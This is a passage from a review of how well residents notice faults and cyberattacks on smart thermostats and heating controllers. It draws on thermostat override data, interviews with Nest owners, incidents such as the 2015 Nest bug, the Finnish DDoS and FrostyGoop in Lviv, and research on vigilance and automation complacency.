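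The temperature changes are usually small, at least where owners set the limit. Ecobee's thermostats have a slider for this, and *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* examined its position in 15,379 participating homes. Nearly half allowed the utility to move the target by up to 2 °F (1.1 °C) during an event, and by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) beforehand to cool or heat the home in advance. Utilities may have made smaller changes than owners allowed. Only 13.6% of the 112,983 households in the data participated. Some of the others had no programme in their area, but people who dislike outside control had good reason not to join, so participants may override changes less often than the whole population would.

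### How quickly people override

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) used records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats to model how long people take to override a change in the target temperature. On average, residents who adjusted the target by 2 °F did so after about 30 minutes, and those who adjusted it by 8 °F (4.4 °C) did so after about 15. The study treats the size of the adjustment as a measure of how uncomfortable residents were.

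The average delays include only people who overrode, not those who never reacted, so they don't show that people generally notice a heating fault within half an hour. Rooms also change temperature too slowly for the drift alone to explain such quick reactions. At the rates given earlier for British homes, a house with no heating loses about 0.3 °C in 30 minutes. Someone who overrides after 15 minutes may have been uncomfortable already, or may have seen the new target on the display.

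Longer demand-response events are harder on residents. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* studied 403 Californian households and found that overrides halved the savings in cooling load. After 160 minutes, the overrides had pushed the load above what it would have been without the programme. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* concludes that discomfort builds up over time before people act, and that routine also matters. A heating fault that made a room uncomfortable all evening would give discomfort time to build up in the same way.

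### Why an override rate is not a detection rate

A rate of 12.9% could mean that everybody noticed the event and about one in eight minded enough to act, or that only 15% noticed and most of those acted. These two populations would differ greatly in how well they could oversee a controller, but their thermostat records could look the same.

Some overrides also have nothing to do with the event. Suppose a household changes its thermostat twice a day, at random times during 16 waking hours. It would make a change during about 31% of three-hour events, while a household that makes one change a week would do so during about 3%. This may partly explain why Sarran and colleagues found that how often a household usually changes its thermostat mattered so much. Comparing each event with the same hours on ordinary days would show how many overrides were coincidences, which are equivalent to false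 alarms here.

Conversely, some people who know about an event do not override it. The 2019 ecobee study mentions residents who turn the heating up in advance because they expect the utility to turn it down. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* lists several motives for overriding, including discomfort, control over spending, control over the timing of activities at home, and a general wish for autonomy.

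The clearest evidence that people can notice what their thermostats are doing without overriding them is from a heatwave in California. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025) compared the state's voluntary requests to save electricity, called Flex Alerts, with an emergency alert sent to phones across the state. The Flex Alerts quickly lost their effect as people got used to them. The emergency alert reversed this and also made people less likely to override automatic adjustments to their thermostats, which tripled the effect of the demand response technology. Because the alert didn't cool their homes, people presumably felt the heat as much as before and chose to put up with it. The override rate therefore fell when they had more reason than usual to know what their thermostats were doing.

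The fading response to the ordinary requests is also a bad sign for fault alerts, which would have to hold people's attention for years.

Most of these records concern cooling. For heating, *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) reports a utility pilot in which participants opted out at a rate of 6% in winter events and 13% in summer ones. In Favero and colleagues' laboratory study, participants complained about cooling sooner than about warming, which would suggest more opt-outs in winter. But the laboratory did not allow participants to put on a jumper, as people can at home, and it is easier to add clothes in winter than to keep removing them in summer. The winter and summer events may also have differed in length or time of day. The pilot's staff had taken care to educate the participants, so many probably knew why the temperature was changing.

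*Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the settings of smart radiator valves in 47 flats over 12 months and classed about a quarter of the households as having little or no interaction with the controls. Because these households rarely change the settings anyway, a lack of changes during a fault would not be evidence that they were warm or that they had failed to notice the cold.

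### How owners of a learning thermostat read odd behaviour

Researchers have to ask people what they think when a thermostat does something strange. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 US households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest learned a schedule, and its Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature when the motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

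At first, many owners watched the thermostat closely. Several checked its learned schedule for unreasonable entries, and one said he looked now and then "to see if it has added something crazy". They also used the Energy History, a log of when the heating or cooling had run. Nobody was paying the Nest owners to find problems, yet they did more monitoring than the Squid households did before their warning. They had just bought a new $249 gadget, though, and most of the people in charge of it were technically skilled men.

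Users who noticed a problem did not always find its cause. One man pressed the thermostat whenever Auto-Away came on while he was at home, to signal that he was there. When the feature later stopped coming on often enough, he suspected that he had pressed it too much and taught it the wrong thing. It took him months to conclude that the thermostat had been installed in a bad place for detecting movement.

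Another owner deleted some temporary settings that the Nest had learned, and the thermostat then stopped learning. He did not know why and said it was "probably my fault". Participants in the experiment with unannounced attacks had similarly blamed themselves.

A man who worked at home noticed that it was getting warm and found the room at about 80 °F (27 °C). The thermostat's Auto-Away feature had come on although he was there. He lowered the temperature and turned the feature off, but he was unsure that this would work, so he walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he discovered that the air conditioner had run all day in an empty home. He had diagnosed the original fault correctly and stopped it, but his fix wasted energy when he was out. He still left Auto-Away off because he expected it to fail again.

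Sometimes the controller was working as designed, and the owner correctly understood what was wrong with the design. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter during a visit, and the Nest learned the change as if it were routine. He understood this, but said he felt he had "lost control over it" and was thinking of removing the thermostat. Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag such exceptions so that the controller does not learn from them. Such a flag would also help during a fault or attack, because residents could warm a cold room without teaching the controller a false preference.

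### How attention fades

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, went back to nine of the same households 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest. Many participants could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History, and many had not done so for six months or more. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy. Most now used it only to turn the temperature up or down.

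One man had not checked the log for about a year but assumed the thermostat was working. He said this was because it was computerised and fancy and lit up when you put your hand near it. Others had better reasons to trust theirs, since the schedule had settled and the rooms were comfortable. One of them said he no longer thought about the thermostat except when he felt too hot or too cold.

Before the interviews, the researchers asked participants for current screenshots of their schedules and Energy Histories, and then asked them to look at these again. In four of the nine households, someone was surprised to find that the Nest was not working as they had believed. The table lists three of these discoveries alongside two problems found without an interviewer.

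| Problem | How long it had lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The "Away" setting cooled an empty home to 80 °F, although the owner's normal setting for an empty home was 85 °F | About a year | Interview |
| The cooling came on during a weekend when the owners were away and thought it would stay off | Not reported | Interview |
| One of a couple's two thermostats had no schedule, although its learning was on | Not reported | Interview |
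| Auto-Away had stopped detecting that nobody was home | Several days | The owner discovered it |
| The owner of a manual thermostat forgot to turn it up from 64 °F to 70 °F (18 °C to 21 °C) | Two days | Her husband remarked on the cold, two days in a row |

The man with the wrong "Away" temperature had not chosen it; it was already set when he turned the feature on. When it is 104 °F outside, as it can be in his home state of Arizona, keeping a home at 80 °F instead of 85 °F means removing about 26% more heat, if heat gain is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. The waste was therefore substantial, even though he had an accurate log of it on his phone.

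Yang and colleagues remark that the participants would not have noticed these problems without the follow-up interviews. This is a guess, but a reasonable one where a setting had gone unquestioned for a year. The proportion of households affected is much less certain. Four of the nine households in the sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%, and the ten original households that did not take part in the follow-up may have been different.

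At least two of the three faults found in the interviews occurred while nobody was home, so the owners could not have felt them. The couple with the missing schedule had apparently been comfortable enough not to ask questions. The interviews therefore show that faults can persist when the log is the only sign of them and people have stopped reading it, but not that people would live with a cold bedroom for a year.

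The manual thermostat is a better test of noticing by feel. Its owner was keeping a daily comfort diary for the researchers, yet she did not realise the home was 3 °C below its usual setting until her husband mentioned it. She wrote afterwards that people adapt to a wider range of temperatures than they recognise. Her husband noticed when he came home, which suggests that someone arriving can sometimes judge a room's temperature better than someone who has been sitting in it, although a cool hall can feel warm to someone coming in on a freezing night.

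### When a wrong theory makes a fault look normal

A resident can recognise a fault only by comparing what the heating does with what it should do, and many people are mistaken about what it should do. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) used interviews in Michigan to identify two everyday theories of the thermostat. People who hold the feedback theory think the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. People who hold the valve theory think it works like a tap or an accelerator pedal, so that a higher setting makes heat flow faster and the resident keeps the temperature steady by matching that flow to the house's heat loss.

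For an ordinary thermostat and a single-speed furnace, the feedback theory is essentially right. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The evidence was thin:

- Of the 12 people in his detailed interviews, two described the valve theory in full and at least three more described part of it.
- In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of the residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house to the desired temperature faster.
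- Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would set a thermostat above the temperature they wanted in order to heat a house quickly, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

Someone could give answers like the students' without believing the valve theory. Kempton points out that a person coming in from the cold still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because their clothes and the walls take longer to warm up. Setting the thermostat high for a while therefore makes sense for comfort. Some modern heat pumps also vary their output, and may heat a room faster when the target is higher.

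The theories matter for oversight because they predict different things in cold weather. The home in the earlier heat pump example needs 6 kW to stay at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and 8 kW when it is 0 °C. A working system with enough capacity supplies the extra heat without anyone touching the thermostat. But if a fault limits the heat pump to 6 kW and there is no backup heater, the room will settle at 15 °C.

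Someone who holds the feedback theory should find this suspicious, but someone who holds the valve theory would expect it from a healthy system, because a fixed flow of heat keeps a house a fixed number of degrees warmer than the outdoors. According to Kempton, such a person follows the rule that you have to turn up the heat when it gets colder outside. They would turn up the thermostat, but nothing would happen because the faulty pump was already working at full output. They might then become suspicious, or they could decide that the weather was too cold for the heating.

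The valve theory can also protect people from false alarms. Draughts and uneven heating make some rooms in many houses colder in cold weather, even when the system is working. Someone who holds the feedback theory might take a cold room as a sign that the thermostat is broken, while someone who holds the valve theory would expect the cold and turn up the heat, which is a sensible response. In signal-detection terms, the valve theory makes people less ready to call a cold room a fault, whether or not there is one. Kempton did not study faults, so this is an inference from his account rather than a measured result.

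With a learning controller, the habit of turning the thermostat up high causes a problem that did not exist in 1986. Suppose a resident of a home with Squid wants 20 °C but sets 24 °C to heat the room faster when the price is 10 pence. With the published starting values, the controller's next target at that price will be 21 °C instead of 19.5 °C. If the resident then finds the room too warm, the cause will be their own earlier setting, which the log will show accurately, but they could easily mistake it for a controller fault.

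Kempton also looked at two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 families in almost identical townhouses in New Jersey. One family changed the setting mainly at mealtimes, at bedtime or when people came and went, which fits the feedback theory. Another changed it at least hourly whenever they seemed to be awake, with settings from 16 to 29 °C. He took this as a sign of the valve theory but acknowledged that the family might have been arguing about the temperature. He could not find out because he had no interviews with the families whose thermostats were recorded.

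### The missing link between logs and residents' accounts

Forty years later, most research still has the same gap. Korus-Du and colleagues collected their 541 studies from engineering, psychology, sociology, design and other fields, 286 through database searches up to May 2026 and 255 from reference lists. They found that many studies check only one link between the controller and the resident, such as the accuracy of a sensor or a prediction. Fewer combine long-term logs with reliable measurements of the room, the controller's explanations, and accounts from everyone in the household.

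This gap makes overrides hard to interpret. A control engineer may count an override as a prediction error, while a researcher who studies households would trace it to a disagreement about the temperature, and both can be right. Korus-Du and colleagues conclude that distinguishing such explanations requires evidence from the room and the residents as well as the log.

Low energy use is similarly ambiguous. It may come from an efficient home, a resident who likes cool rooms, or one who is cold and can't afford more heat. A programme that looked for faults only in homes with high consumption would miss a heating system that was failing to heat.

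Asking one person per household may not be enough either. Korus-Du and colleagues note that whoever owns the app account can end up in control while everyone else becomes a passive user. In the households Yang and Newman studied, 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men. One woman believed that the Nest sensed when the family was home and knew what temperature they wanted. Her husband was the one who found that one of their thermostats had no schedule. The person who reads the log may be at work while someone who has never opened it spends the day in a cold room.

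### Unnoticed, unreported or left alone

Equipment can also deteriorate without anybody changing a setting. Korus-Du and colleagues list ageing, dirt, corrosion, refrigerant condition and drifting controls among the causes of declining heating performance, and warn that short trials can miss them. A thermostat's log may contain only indirect signs of these faults, such as longer running times.

Running time is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal. One of the Nest owners saw in his Energy History that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the target by 1 °F (0.6 °C), and it then ran for only six or seven. He credited the new setting, which surely helped. But if it was 30 °C outside and he had been keeping the home at 24 °C, the change would have reduced the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by less than a tenth, so cooler weather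 may have caused much of the remaining drop in running time. He also could not have learned from the log whether ten hours was too long for a healthy machine of that size in that house.

Repair records have a different weakness, because they contain only the faults that somebody reported. Suppose 200 of a company's heat pumps have a fault that wastes energy, and ten customers call about it. The records would be the same whether only 20 customers noticed the fault and half of them called, or all 200 noticed and 190 thought it was not worth a phone call, could not afford the repair or expected the company to find the fault itself. Better warnings would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second, where customers need an easier or cheaper way to get a repair.

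Thermostat records alone can't separate these cases, however many homes they cover. Researchers would have to ask residents whether their heating was working properly, before anyone told them, and then have a technician inspect it. They would also need to inspect homes whose residents reported no problem, as well as some healthy systems, to count misses and false alarms.

The follow-up interviews with Nest owners came closer than the large datasets, though no technician was involved. The owners who were surprised by their own logs had not noticed the fault, which explains why they did not report it. Another owner knew of two schedule changes that would save energy but had made neither because, he said, the thermostat needed so little adjustment that he did not remember to do it. One woman, after learning that the cooling had been running while she was out, said she might start checking the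 thermostat before she left each day, then admitted that she would not.

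## Reported failures and intrusions

Incident reports, like repair records, exist only because somebody noticed a problem. But unlike thermostat records, they sometimes describe what residents felt and who eventually found the cause. Homes lost their heating in three cases, one caused by a faulty software update, one by internet traffic that overloaded the controllers, and one by an attack that made controllers report false measurements.

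### A software update that switched off thermostats

In December 2015, Nest sent its thermostats a software update with a bug that could drain the battery. The bug had no visible effect for about two weeks, and then some thermostats shut down. Nick Bilton, a writer for The New York Times, woke to a cold home after his thermostat switched off overnight, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016). IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* describes other owners who woke in the early hours to freezing temperatures and worried about burst pipes.

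Anyone at home could tell that the heating was off and that the thermostat had failed. But the failure came two weeks after the update, so an owner had little reason to suspect the update. Complaints from many owners at once were better evidence of a common cause. According to Sophos' *Nest smart thermostat glitch leaves cold feet and steaming mad customers* (2016), users began complaining in January, Bilton was the first to report the problem in the press, and Nest confirmed it. Engadget published the company's explanation on 14 January, so the public learned the cause within two weeks of the first failures, though Nest's engineers may have known sooner.

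Owners could restore the heating without knowing the cause. According to Digital Trends, they had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it by USB for about an hour and press a series of buttons. Some owners went back to their old thermostats instead. eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) reports that Nest also sent out an automatic fix, which its spokesman said would help the "vast majority" of affected customers. A thermostat with a flat battery presumably could not download the fix.

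The failure was most dangerous in empty homes, where nobody would feel the temperature drop. Some people used a Nest to keep the pipes from freezing in a second home. A thermostat without power can't send temperature readings, so the only warning would have been that the readings had stopped. An owner who noticed would still have had to go there, or send somebody, to charge the device.

Nest did not say how many customers the bug affected, according to Fine Homebuilding's *Nest glitch leaves some cold* (2016). Press accounts also disagree about what Nest's 99.5% recovery figure refers to. AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky customers* reports that 99.5% of Nest's customers were back online, while Digital Trends says the fix worked for 99.5% of those affected. If a company had a million customers and a bug affected 10,000 of them, up to 5,000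 homes would still have a dead thermostat under the first version and 50 under the second.

### Two apartment blocks in Finland

In autumn 2016, two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, Finland, lost heating and hot water in freezing weather. Malicious internet traffic had overloaded the heating-control computers, which restarted every five minutes and eventually stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers leave Finnish residents cold after DDoS attack knocks out heating systems*.

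Valtia, the company that managed the buildings, had signs of a problem that did not depend on residents. OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) quotes an account in which the controllers issued strange alarms and Valtia could not reach them remotely. Its staff then went to the buildings. Even there, the cause was not apparent to routine maintenance workers because they had little or no training in network attacks, according to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*. Tenants were therefore unlikely to identify the cause from a cold radiator.

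A technician restored the heating by disconnecting the controllers from the internet. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) describes this as switching the systems to manual and moving them behind firewalls. Disconnecting the controllers worked regardless of who was behind the traffic, much like the safe first action that Vasalou and colleagues recommend for home controllers. But the manager had access to the equipment, and the tenants presumably did not.

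How long the diagnosis took is unclear because press reports give different dates. Nextgov says the blocks had no heat from 3 to 4 November, while OODA Loop's quotation dates the attack from late October to 3 November, although both cite The Security Ledger. The Register's *Finns chilling as DDoS knocks out building control system* (2016) says residents were cold for more than a week. Some of these accounts may have confused the length of the attack with the length of the heating outage.

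The Register, Metropolitan.fi and IBTimes UK cite the manager and technical specialists, but no residents. IBTimes UK says the residents "presumably" had cold showers. These reports establish that the heating failed, but not when residents noticed, what they thought was wrong or whether they called anyone.

According to Viestintävirasto's *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual security report of Finland's communications regulator, the attackers were using the controllers in an attack aimed outside the country, and the controllers could not cope with the extra traffic. The attackers apparently had no interest in the heating itself. Controllers that could handle the traffic could have taken part in the same attack and kept the flats warm, just as the infected cameras in McDermott and colleagues' test kept streaming.

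The regulator's report also mentions a May 2016 case in which criminals reportedly broke into the remote management of refrigeration systems at ice rinks and used it to send text messages to paid services. They could have done this without affecting the ice, so an unexpected phone bill would have been a more likely sign than melting ice.

### A district of Lviv without heat

On the night of 22 January 2024, attackers disrupted the district heating in Lviv, in western Ukraine. District heating supplies many buildings from a shared network, so residents did not control the equipment that failed. The fullest account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), from the security company Dragos, which draws on information from Ukraine's security service. It describes how the controllers gave inaccurate measurements, so the heating system ran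 incorrectly. The utility also could no longer monitor the affected controllers.

Residents could feel that their radiators were cold, so they had good evidence of a problem even when the operators' readings were wrong or missing. If the heating stopped at 10 pm in a well-insulated flat at 20 °C, with −5 °C outside, the earlier cooling formula with a time constant of 50 hours gives an indoor temperature of about 16 °C by 7 am. Residents who then ran a hot tap would have had a second sign of the failure. Graham and colleagues do not report whether the utility first learned of the failure from its instruments or from its customers.

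The next day the utility, Lvivteploenergo, announced on its website that a hacker attack had disrupted the system that managed the heat supply (LB.ua, *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack*, 2024). But the mayor called the incident a malfunction and said that a suspicion of outside interference still needed checking (Kraevskaya, *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*). Residents had no means of telling which statement was right.

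The technical details took much longer to emerge. Dragos discovered the malware FrostyGoop in April 2024. In July, six months after the homes went cold, it published its conclusion that the attackers had used the malware. The investigation found that the intruders might have entered the utility's network on 17 April 2023, 280 days before the attack. Residents would have felt no effect during those nine months.

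Accounts of the damage differ widely:

| Account | What lost heating | How long it took to recover |
|---|---|---|
| City council, via LB.ua | 324 heating points | Utility expected restoration by 9 pm on 23 January |
| Graham and colleagues | Over 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days |
| Security service, via The Record | More than 600 households | "Quickly" |
| SCADASEC, via Trout | 324 heating units | Half in six hours, all in thirteen |

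The figure of 600 households comes from a security service spokesperson quoted in The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. It is probably a slip, because 600 households across 324 heating points would mean fewer than two per point, which makes little sense for apartment blocks. Six hundred buildings would be possible if a typical heating point served about two of them.

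The last row is from Trout's *FrostyGoop. A calmer look at the Lviv incident*, a security vendor's comparison of the Dragos report with a rival analysis called SCADASEC. The rival analysis also questions whether the controllers that Dragos identified regulated the heating at all. Trout sells protection for industrial networks, so its judgement deserves some caution, but the shorter outage fits what officials said at the time. Kraevskaya's article quotes the mayor describing a malfunction "last night" and reports that the district already had its heating back, with hot water at 30%. The mayor had reasons to sound reassuring, but thousands of residents could have contradicted him if their heating had still been off. Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) repeats the figure of nearly two days, but it is reporting on the Dragos study, so it is not independent confirmation.

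The disagreement matters more for how much people suffered than for whether they noticed. In the example flat, the temperature would fall to about 14 °C after 13 hours without heating and to about 5 °C after 48 hours, and residents would notice either.

### When the person changing the heating is a partner

*A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues, 2025) includes domestic abuse among the crimes that connected devices can make easier. An abusive partner could use a smart thermostat to turn off the heating remotely or keep undoing the victim's settings. Intrusion-detection software might miss this because the controller would be working normally and the commands would come from a genuine account.

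The victim can feel the cold, but may find it harder to establish the cause than someone whose account a stranger has broken into. If the household shares one login, the log may record an override without showing who made it. If only the partner has the app, the victim can't read the log at all. If the partner denies touching the thermostat, the victim has only their own memory. In the experiment with unannounced attacks, people blamed themselves or a housemate for changes that researchers had made, even though nobody in those homes was trying to make them doubt themselves.

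Other people may also dismiss the victim's report. Suppose 1,000 people complain that their thermostat changes by itself, and an abusive partner is responsible in 20 cases. A helpline that always blamed the schedule or a glitch would be right 98% of the time but would fail all 20 victims. A log showing who made each change would help more than a better fault detector, if the victim could see the log.

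The remedy is also different. Resetting the learned preferences would not help, because the partner could change the temperature again. The victim would need to remove the partner's access, which the partner would probably notice. A victim who fears the partner's reaction may therefore know what is wrong and still leave the settings alone. The thermostat's records would then look the same as if the victim had not noticed.

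### What reported cases leave out

The three heating failures became public after homes went cold. They are good evidence that people can notice a failure when they lose heat, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all faults and attacks people notice.

Suppose 1,000 homes have a fault. The heating stops in 100 of them, and 90 of these faults are reported. The fault only wastes energy in the other 900, and 9 of these are reported. Cold homes then account for 91% of the 99 reports but only 10% of the faults. Somebody noticed the problem in every reported case, but about 90% of the faults are not reported.

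Faults that affect many homes at once are also more likely to be publicised. If each affected household has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a fault to the press, a fault in one home will almost certainly go unreported. With 10,000 affected homes, the chance that at least one household reports it is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. These figures assume that households act independently. In fact, one person's online complaint encourages others, but the bias is still real. In the Nest case, one of the affected customers happened to write for The New York Times. An attack that poisoned the evening profile of a single household would be unlikely to make the news, even if the residents worked out what had happened.

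The research literature does not fill the gap. Brown and colleagues found 253 papers on attacks against consumer devices and sorted them by type of evidence:

| Type of evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 112 |
| Speculation by experts | 71 |
| Simulation | 51 |
| Speculation by the paper's own author | 13 |
| Real world | 5 |
| Speculation by users | 1 |

Only 2% of the papers fall into the real-world category, which can also include demonstrations by researchers. This does not mean that real attacks are rare, because the review left out news articles and other work that was not peer-reviewed, and academics find it easier to attack a device in a laboratory than to find a victim. Brown and colleagues cite a count of 77.9 million malware attacks on connected devices in the first half of 2023, though such counts may include many failed attempts.

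Some evidence does not depend on owners noticing anything. Viestintävirasto surveys Finnish networks every year for unprotected automation systems, and it recorded about 16,000 Mirai malware infections in Finland over one weekend in November 2016, mostly in broadband modems. The Register relays a Finnish newspaper report that the Lappeenranta attack also involved Mirai. If so, the two apartment blocks left cold were a conspicuous exception among thousands of infections, many of which the devices' owners may never have noticed.

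Before telling owners that their devices are infected with malware, researchers could ask what they had noticed. This would work for infections that leave traces on the network, but not for a fault such as a sticking radiator valve, which leaves none.

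## What studies of people monitoring other automated systems found

Unlike incident reports, laboratory experiments can show how many faults people miss, because the experimenter knows when every failure happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested people who watch radar screens, aircraft instruments and medical images. These people were told to look for problems and weren't doing household tasks such as cooking at the same time, so the results do not apply directly to homes.

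### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about the work of tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and Norman Mackworth began a series of experiments.

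Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth devised. A pointer moved around a blank surface in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Performance dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely.

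Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. Some participants learned that a simulated aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this made no difference. Others got a phone message after an hour urging them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made it worse overall. The Squid researchers' weekly calls to households may likewise have made people more attentive.

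Shalev describes the decline as drastic and concludes that people cannot keep up their performance for long periods. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a smaller decline, with accuracy falling by about 10% after half an hour and more gradually after that. Those figures suggest that people could still do the task.

The chapter also reports that the decline often involves no loss of sensitivity. As a session goes on, people detect fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are and become more reluctant to report one. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are hard to distinguish and events come quickly.

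Residents usually glance at a thermostat rather than watch it continuously, so tiredness from long watching should hardly matter. But if people become reluctant to report signals because they learn that signals are rare, residents could become reluctant without ever watching for long.

### Rare targets

Reading a log is more like searching than keeping watch, because the reader looks through many ordinary entries for one that is wrong. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in luggage and tumours, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

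Experts doing their own jobs can also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 cases together. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because reading 100 cases for a study differs from an ordinary working day in other ways too.

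The effect can be much larger when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 7% (in half the images) | 30% (in 1% of images) |
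| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (in half the cases) | 30% (in ordinary clinical work) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

The rate assumed earlier for a household, one attack in ten years, is one in about 3,650 evenings, or 0.03%, which is less than a fifth of 0.15%. The comparison understates the resident's chance of noticing a little, because a player has one brief chance to spot an item, whereas a poisoned profile stays wrong every evening until somebody repairs it.

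Missing rare targets can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a resident can tell faulty evenings from normal ones with a d′ of 1.5, the value estimated earlier for the false-price attacks in the Squid trial. If a share p of evenings is faulty and a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, signal detection theory gives the response bias that keeps the average cost lowest:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′.

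| Situation | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of evenings faulty, both errors equally costly | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 1% of evenings faulty, both errors equally costly | 3.1 | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% of evenings faulty, a miss 20 times as costly | 1.1 | 38% | 3% |

The resident's ability to recognise faults is the same in all three rows. Someone who thinks missing a fault would at worst mean wearing a jumper should hardly ever report one, while someone whose pipes might freeze should report faults much more readily. A low detection rate in homes would therefore not prove that residents were inattentive, and training them to recognise faults would help less if they still thought reporting was not worth the trouble.

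### When the automation works predictably

People in the searches above did all the looking themselves, but an automated controller does some of it for a resident, and this help can make people less careful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people carry out simulated flight tasks on a computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while the automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

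The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant or varied.

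This experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. Detection was poor when reliability was constant and people had other work to do. The constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor, so the result does not show that good automation makes its users careless, though people often read it that way. A home controller that behaves the same way for months, in a house full of other things to do, meets both conditions.

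Varying reliability would not necessarily help people monitor a smart home. The flight participants knew what counted as a malfunction, but the residents in the experiment with unannounced attacks often mistook an attack for an ordinary glitch. Frequent glitches may keep people watching but make attacks harder to recognize.

A single failure is closer to what most households would face. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reported that more people detected the only failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. This happened with a simple monitoring task and with a complex one that participants combined with other tasks. People who did only the complex task detected the failure equally well early and late. As in the 1993 experiment, monitoring suffered less when people had no other work.

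*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not prevent it. The review also describes automation bias, which leads to errors of omission and commission. In a smart home, an error of omission would be ignoring a cold room because no alert has arrived, and an error of commission would be resetting a healthy profile because a mistaken alert recommends it. The review says that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

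Complacency can cancel out the benefit of an alert system. As a hypothetical example, suppose residents notice 50% of faults without an alert system, but only 10% of the faults the system misses once they rely on it. If the system detects 80% of faults, the household learns of 82% in total, but if it detects only 40%, the household learns of 46%, which is fewer than with no system. Testing the software alone is therefore not enough, because it doesn't measure how many faults residents stop noticing.

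One remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved monitoring, whether the timing was set by a model or by the person's own performance. A thermostat could prompt its owner to control the heating manually for one evening a month, but many people bought the thermostat to avoid that work and could decline.

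### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers who automate a process usually keep a person to watch it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people do this job badly. She wrote about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft, and based her argument on other people's research rather than a new experiment.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, much of which is waiting for something to go wrong. Since people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens, designers add an alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, but operators will not watch it closely if it has worked for a long time. Keeping a log is a traditional way to make operators look at the display, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

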